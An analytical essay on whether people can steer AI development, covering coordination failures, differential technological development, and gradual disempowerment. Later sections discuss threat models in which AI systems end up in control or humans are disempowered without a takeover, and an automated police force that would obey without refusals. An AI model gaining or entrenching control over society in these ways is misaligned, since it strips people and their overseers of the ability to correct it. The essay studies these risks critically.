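A legislator can vote for a law to slow AI, and even see it pass, without gaining any control over AI. The law might cover only systems that nobody was going to build, or companies might move the work abroad. Agency over a technology requires four things:

- real alternatives: the person or group could do more than one thing;
- foresight: they know enough about where the options lead to tell them apart;
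- joint action: if the choice takes several people, those people can decide together and keep to the decision;
- a difference in outcome: what happens to the technology depends on what they choose.

The table applies these conditions to AI.

| | Real alternatives | Foresight | Joint action | Difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher | Can change jobs or subjects | Good about one project | Needs colleagues | Usually small |
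| A company | Can pause or build something else | Good about its own models | Easy inside the company, legally risky with rivals | Large for its own models, small for the industry |
| A state | Can ban, tax, fund or buy | Depends on what companies disclose | Can pass and enforce laws | Large at home, limited abroad |
| Humanity | Anything physically possible | Scattered among many people | Very weak | Complete |

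Researchers can nearly always quit, but somebody else will usually do the work. Drago thinks some of them matter more than this suggests, because so few people can do frontier research. He reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, then added about half a billion to persuade them to accept. Such an offer indicates how much one company would gain by hiring that person, but not how much the field would lose if they left it. The hire might help Meta overtake a competitor without making AI arrive any sooner. If the 1,386 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* all quit at once, however, the companies would struggle to replace them.

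The American government comes closest to meeting all four conditions, because it can give the same order to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is weakest on foresight, since it learns much of what it knows about the newest models from the companies that make them. Humanity as a whole has the most alternatives but no procedure for choosing between them. The bifurcation Stiegler hoped for, a turn off the calculated path, requires someone who is able to make it.

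### How free choices produce an outcome nobody chose

Suppose a country has 100 law firms, and each can save 5 units a year by using AI in place of trainees. Trainees eventually become the experienced lawyers whom all the firms hire, so each firm that stops training costs every firm, including itself, 0.1 units a year. A firm that stops therefore gains a net 4.9 units a year. If all 100 stop, each saves 5 units but loses 10, so every firm is 5 units a year worse off.

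Nobody forced the firms to do this, but they were in a prisoner's dilemma, so better forecasting wouldn't have helped. They needed to act together. They could have solved the problem with a levy on firms that don't train anyone, if they had had a way to impose one.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really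 a mistake, since no one chose it.

An outcome can count as chosen even if it is nobody's favourite. If one government wants AI development to continue at full speed, another wants it to stop, and they agree to halve the pace, they have decided together what happens, even though neither got what it wanted. Human control over AI therefore doesn't require people to agree about what AI is for.

### Changing the order of inventions

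People can steer technology without stopping any of it. In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He called this differential technological development.

Suppose a dangerous technology is due in 10 years and its safeguard in 12, leaving people unprotected for two years. If extra funding brings the safeguard forward by 3 years, it arrives a year before the danger. If each unprotected year would have carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the funding has removed a 19 per cent chance of disaster, even though a determinist who predicted that both technologies would exist was right.

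Real forecasts are much less certain. If the errors in the two dates are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, the funding raises the chance that the safeguard comes first from 24 to 64 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the danger would still come first more than a third of the time.

Delaying the dangerous technology by 3 years would also reverse the order. Bostrom had less faith in bans because he thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) finds this too dismissive, arguing that a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. In this example, a ban that fails after 3 years would be enough.

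The claim that inventions come in a fixed order is the most important part of determinism for anyone who wants to steer technology. Even if determinists are right that every important technology will eventually exist, people could still try to develop safeguards before the dangerous technologies that require them. If the order is also fixed, they can't. Governments might delay the whole sequence by a decade, but a danger that comes before its safeguard in that sequence would still arrive first.

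Prerequisites only partly fix the order in which technologies are developed, so people may be able to develop a safeguard before the danger it protects against, as long as the safeguard doesn't depend on that danger. Cryptographers are already developing codes that should withstand quantum computers, although nobody has yet built one powerful enough to break today's codes. Sandberg also sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

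Other safeguards are harder to develop early. In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen suggests that it matters whether countries develop an effective missile shield before or after they deploy large numbers of long-range missiles. But the shield would be difficult to build first, because it needs much the same rockets and guidance as the missiles.

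Before anyone trains a more dangerous model, companies can secure their data centres and governments can set up channels for reporting incidents. But nobody can be sure that a method for monitoring a model will work until that model exists. AI companies often give this as a reason to keep building. Nielsen accepts that the companies need better systems to learn how to align them, but thinks that building them is also likely to make the world less stable.

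### Drago's case for steering AI

Drago calls the belief that people can't change the course of technology "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He dislikes the belief partly because it lets people who speed up a harmful technology escape blame.

Drago's best evidence against technological determinism is the history of AI. Google published the design of the transformer when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit, funded by donors who did not expect a return. According to Drago, most people at OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed, but its release set off the investment boom. He concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer.

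"Decades" is a guess, and probably too high, since chips were getting cheaper anyway and several companies were working on similar models. But even a few years would be enough to change which of two technologies arrives first. The example is weaker as evidence that people can choose a safe technology, because it shows them speeding up a powerful one. If Drago is right about the effect, those decisions also left less time to develop safeguards.

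Drago wants people to use this power deliberately, by developing AI that helps workers before AI that replaces them becomes too advanced. He suggests models that learn one person's knowledge and act for that person, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and powerful tools for narrow tasks. His company works on the personal models. He thinks people should start now, because those who have lost their jobs won't be able to pay for tools that help them work.

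He expects these products to get cheaper as companies sell more of them, as solar panels did. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar panel fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubled. Suppose AI products followed the same rule, and a tool that helps an accountant initially cost twice as much as an agent that replaces one. The tool's total sales would have to double about three more times than the agent's for their costs to match. Governments could pay for some of those early sales, as they did with solar power.

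But buying solar panels did not make coal-fired power stations cheaper, whereas money spent on the accountant's tool could also help improve the agent, because the two may run on the same underlying model. Drago's plan is more promising for products that an automated competitor can't easily copy, such as a model trained on a worker's private records that only the worker controls.

### Prediction and dual use

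Differential technological development requires people to know which technologies are safeguards, which is hard, as Bostrom's original proposal shows. In 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help people deal with others, such as self-replicating nanomachines. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence a safety measure, though he has come to think it may be essential to safety.

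A technology can also be both a safeguard and a weapon. A missile shield protects the country that has it, but may make that country more willing to attack, because it has less to fear from retaliation. Vaccines protect people, but an army could vaccinate its own soldiers and then release the disease. Nielsen still counts vaccines as protective overall. He argues that whether a technology is protective often depends on who has it, and that well-informed people disagree about this while each thinks the answer is obvious.

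Experts have made serious mistakes in predicting the effects of new technologies. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop stealth aircraft. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is harder for technologies with many uses, such as AI.

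Research can also make both a danger and its safeguard arrive sooner. If the 3-year programme in the earlier example sped up both technologies equally, the danger would arrive in year 7 and the safeguard in year 9. People would still be unprotected for two years, and they would have three fewer years to prepare. It is therefore safest to fund work that does little to help anyone build the dangerous technology, such as better air filters against engineered viruses.

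Speeding up safeguards has a big practical advantage over banning dangerous technologies because it needs much less joint action. If 20 organizations could each fund a useful safeguard, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will. But a ban needs every laboratory to comply. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous technology is safe to build, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will build it.

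Markets alone won't reliably produce the safeguards. Nielsen observes that they do produce them when a product visibly harms its own customers. After several Comet airliners crashed in the 1950s, rival manufacturers quickly learned to make safer jets. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow or hard to measure, or when it falls on other people, so governments and donors have to pay for those safeguards.

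### Whether humanity can learn to act together

In his reply to Barnett and colleagues' essay, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that they treat humanity's lack of coordination as permanent. He accepts that humanity is not a very coherent agent today, but sees a trend towards more deliberate large-scale action. A civilization that could act on shared intentions could choose which of the possible inventions to pursue. Heilbroner's remark that the agencies which might control technology were "still rudimentary" also suggests that this capacity could develop.

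Kulveit recommends *The Choice Transition*, an essay that places this idea in a much longer history. For billions of years, physics and then evolution shaped the world without foresight. People can plan, and have even planned how to eradicate smallpox, but they rarely try to steer the whole world over the long term. When they do, their attempts have important unforeseen consequences. The "choice transition" would be the point at which deliberate steering becomes strong enough to determine which new forces gain influence. The steering could come from one ruler or from many groups that are good at spotting problems and agreeing on how to avoid them.

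According to the essay, human control over AI's direction requires powerful actors who understand long-term consequences, care about them and can coordinate. AI might help them understand the consequences by making better forecasts, and help them coordinate by negotiating on people's behalf. An AI inspector could also examine a company's secrets, report only whether the company had broken an agreement, and then delete what it had learned.

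Both sides would have to trust the inspector's software, which could be difficult. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which people wrote innocent-looking code for a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program looked honest but would accept a fake warhead containing very little nuclear material as real. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

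Kulveit is right that past failures don't prove future ones, and cooperation on ozone is a good example of what governments can learn to do. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, thirteen years after scientists warned about CFCs, and AI has changed drastically in much less time. Kulveit describes the situation as a race between people building tools to help humanity coordinate and people making human work worthless.

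*The Choice Transition* says a transition is very likely at some point, but leaves open whether people will be in control. AI systems might be in control instead, or competition between automated companies might become so fierce that nobody can pursue anything except growth.

### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues explore the second of these dangers in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Like Keller, they expect institutions to respond less to people as AI takes over what people used to do.

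The paper compares this with a risk that Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described in 2023, in which companies automate to make decisions faster. Automated companies also prefer to deal with each other, because they can trade without waiting for a person. A company that insists on human negotiators then loses business, even if its customers like its staff.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes how the process would spread beyond the economy. AI-generated material would increasingly shape culture, and governments would rely on AI to run an efficient bureaucracy with little democratic participation. These changes would reinforce each other. Suppose a general strike could once stop 80 per cent of a country's production, but after automation only 10 per cent. The government could then more safely ignore the strikers, including when they demand limits on automation.

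This is a serious problem for the hope that humanity will learn to steer. People might still have alternatives to choose from, and AI might greatly improve their foresight, while their choices make less and less difference. For instance, they could still hold elections, but officials might depend on AI systems that nobody in government could replace.

Barnett has said he objects much less to AI gaining power through law and voluntary trade than by force. But the law firms also acted voluntarily, and all of them ended up worse off. Agreeing to each step doesn't mean agreeing to the overall result, especially if nobody can go back after seeing it.

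Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, by contrast criticizes such scenarios as too determinist. He says they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, above all organized resistance. English workers smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 and threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won a rule that studios can't require them to use it. He adds that workers who lose their jobs to AI may organize better than earlier workers did, because many are highly skilled.

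Jedlička also expects different countries to take different approaches to AI. The European Union might protect workers from sudden job losses, and the Chinese government might keep tighter control over how companies use AI. The expectation of powerful AI could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

Jedlička is right that people will probably resist losing their power. But his examples show that resistance doesn't always succeed, and he admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The writers won because the studios still needed them, so resistance would probably have to succeed before automation had gone very far. A violent upheaval could also change AI's direction without giving anyone control of it.

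The two accounts are easier to reconcile if *Gradual Disempowerment* is a warning about what happens when nobody intervenes. They still disagree about whether an automated police force could put down a revolt. A government can't always rely on thousands of officers to obey an unpopular order, but with obedient machines it might not have to worry about refusals.

*Human agency at stake* attributes people's lack of control to concentrated ownership, not to automation itself. On this view, automation under common ownership could even make people freer, since they would have to do less unwanted work.

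Wider ownership would change who benefits from AI. If the staff of a company owned it and replaced themselves with AI, they would lose their wages but keep the profits. Wider ownership would do less to control AI's direction, because a company owned by its workers still has competitors. The hundred law firms would have faced the same pressure to stop training people if their junior lawyers had owned them. Controlling AI's direction therefore also requires some form of joint action, which wider ownership might make easier by giving more people a stake in the decision.

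### One decision-maker for the world

Assadi considers three ways to keep competition from deciding the future. A world government could forbid harmful practices that give an advantage, or separate governments could agree to avoid them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each society could safely ignore its competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them. Safeguards against AI could help in this way too, since a country that could reliably block AI-run cyberattacks would have less to fear from adopting AI slowly.

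If an unchosen future is certain unless one of these three things happens, its probability is at least the chance that none of them does. Someone who gives each a 40 per cent chance, supposing the others don't happen, must put the chance of an unchosen future at about 22 per cent or more. The assumption of certainty is too strong, because competition often leaves several designs and forms of ownership equally viable. But Assadi is right that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence.

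A world government would be the most direct solution, and also the most dangerous. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate "without falling behind", because there would be no other countries. Its subjects would also have nowhere to flee and no better-run country to compare it with. C. S. Lewis similarly feared that a generation with complete power to shape its descendants would leave them weaker, whatever machines it gave them. One reply in the discussion of *The Choice Transition* is that steering does not require a ruling minority. That is true in principle, but a world government could still acquire one, which would then be very hard to remove.

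Whether one decision-maker is safer than many depends on how far the harm from a mistake spreads. Suppose ten governments each have an independent 10 per cent chance of adopting a disastrous AI policy, and a single world government would have the same chance. If the harm stays within each country, the ten governments are very unlikely to all fail at once, whereas the world government would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone. If one country's mistake is enough to harm the whole world, the chance of a global disaster is about 65 per cent with ten governments and 10 per cent with a world government.

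There is a good argument for a global authority over the few AI activities that could endanger everyone, such as the largest training runs. That argument doesn't justify letting the same authority decide which jobs to automate or who should own the machines, because countries can learn from each other's mistakes on those questions. A world government with power over everything would let humanity decide what happens with AI, but most people would lose most of their say in other decisions.

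Groups can also control a shared danger without a ruler. In the 1970s fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and enforced these rules themselves. But a fisher can see a boat in the wrong place, while a government can't easily see what another country's data centre is doing. An agreement on AI would probably need international inspectors, much as the one on nuclear weapons does.

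Inspectors' powers could grow beyond what governments had agreed to. As a precaution, the agreement could lapse every ten years unless its members renewed it. That would make it easier to end an abusive authority, but a government that expected the agreement to lapse would have a reason to prepare for an AI race.
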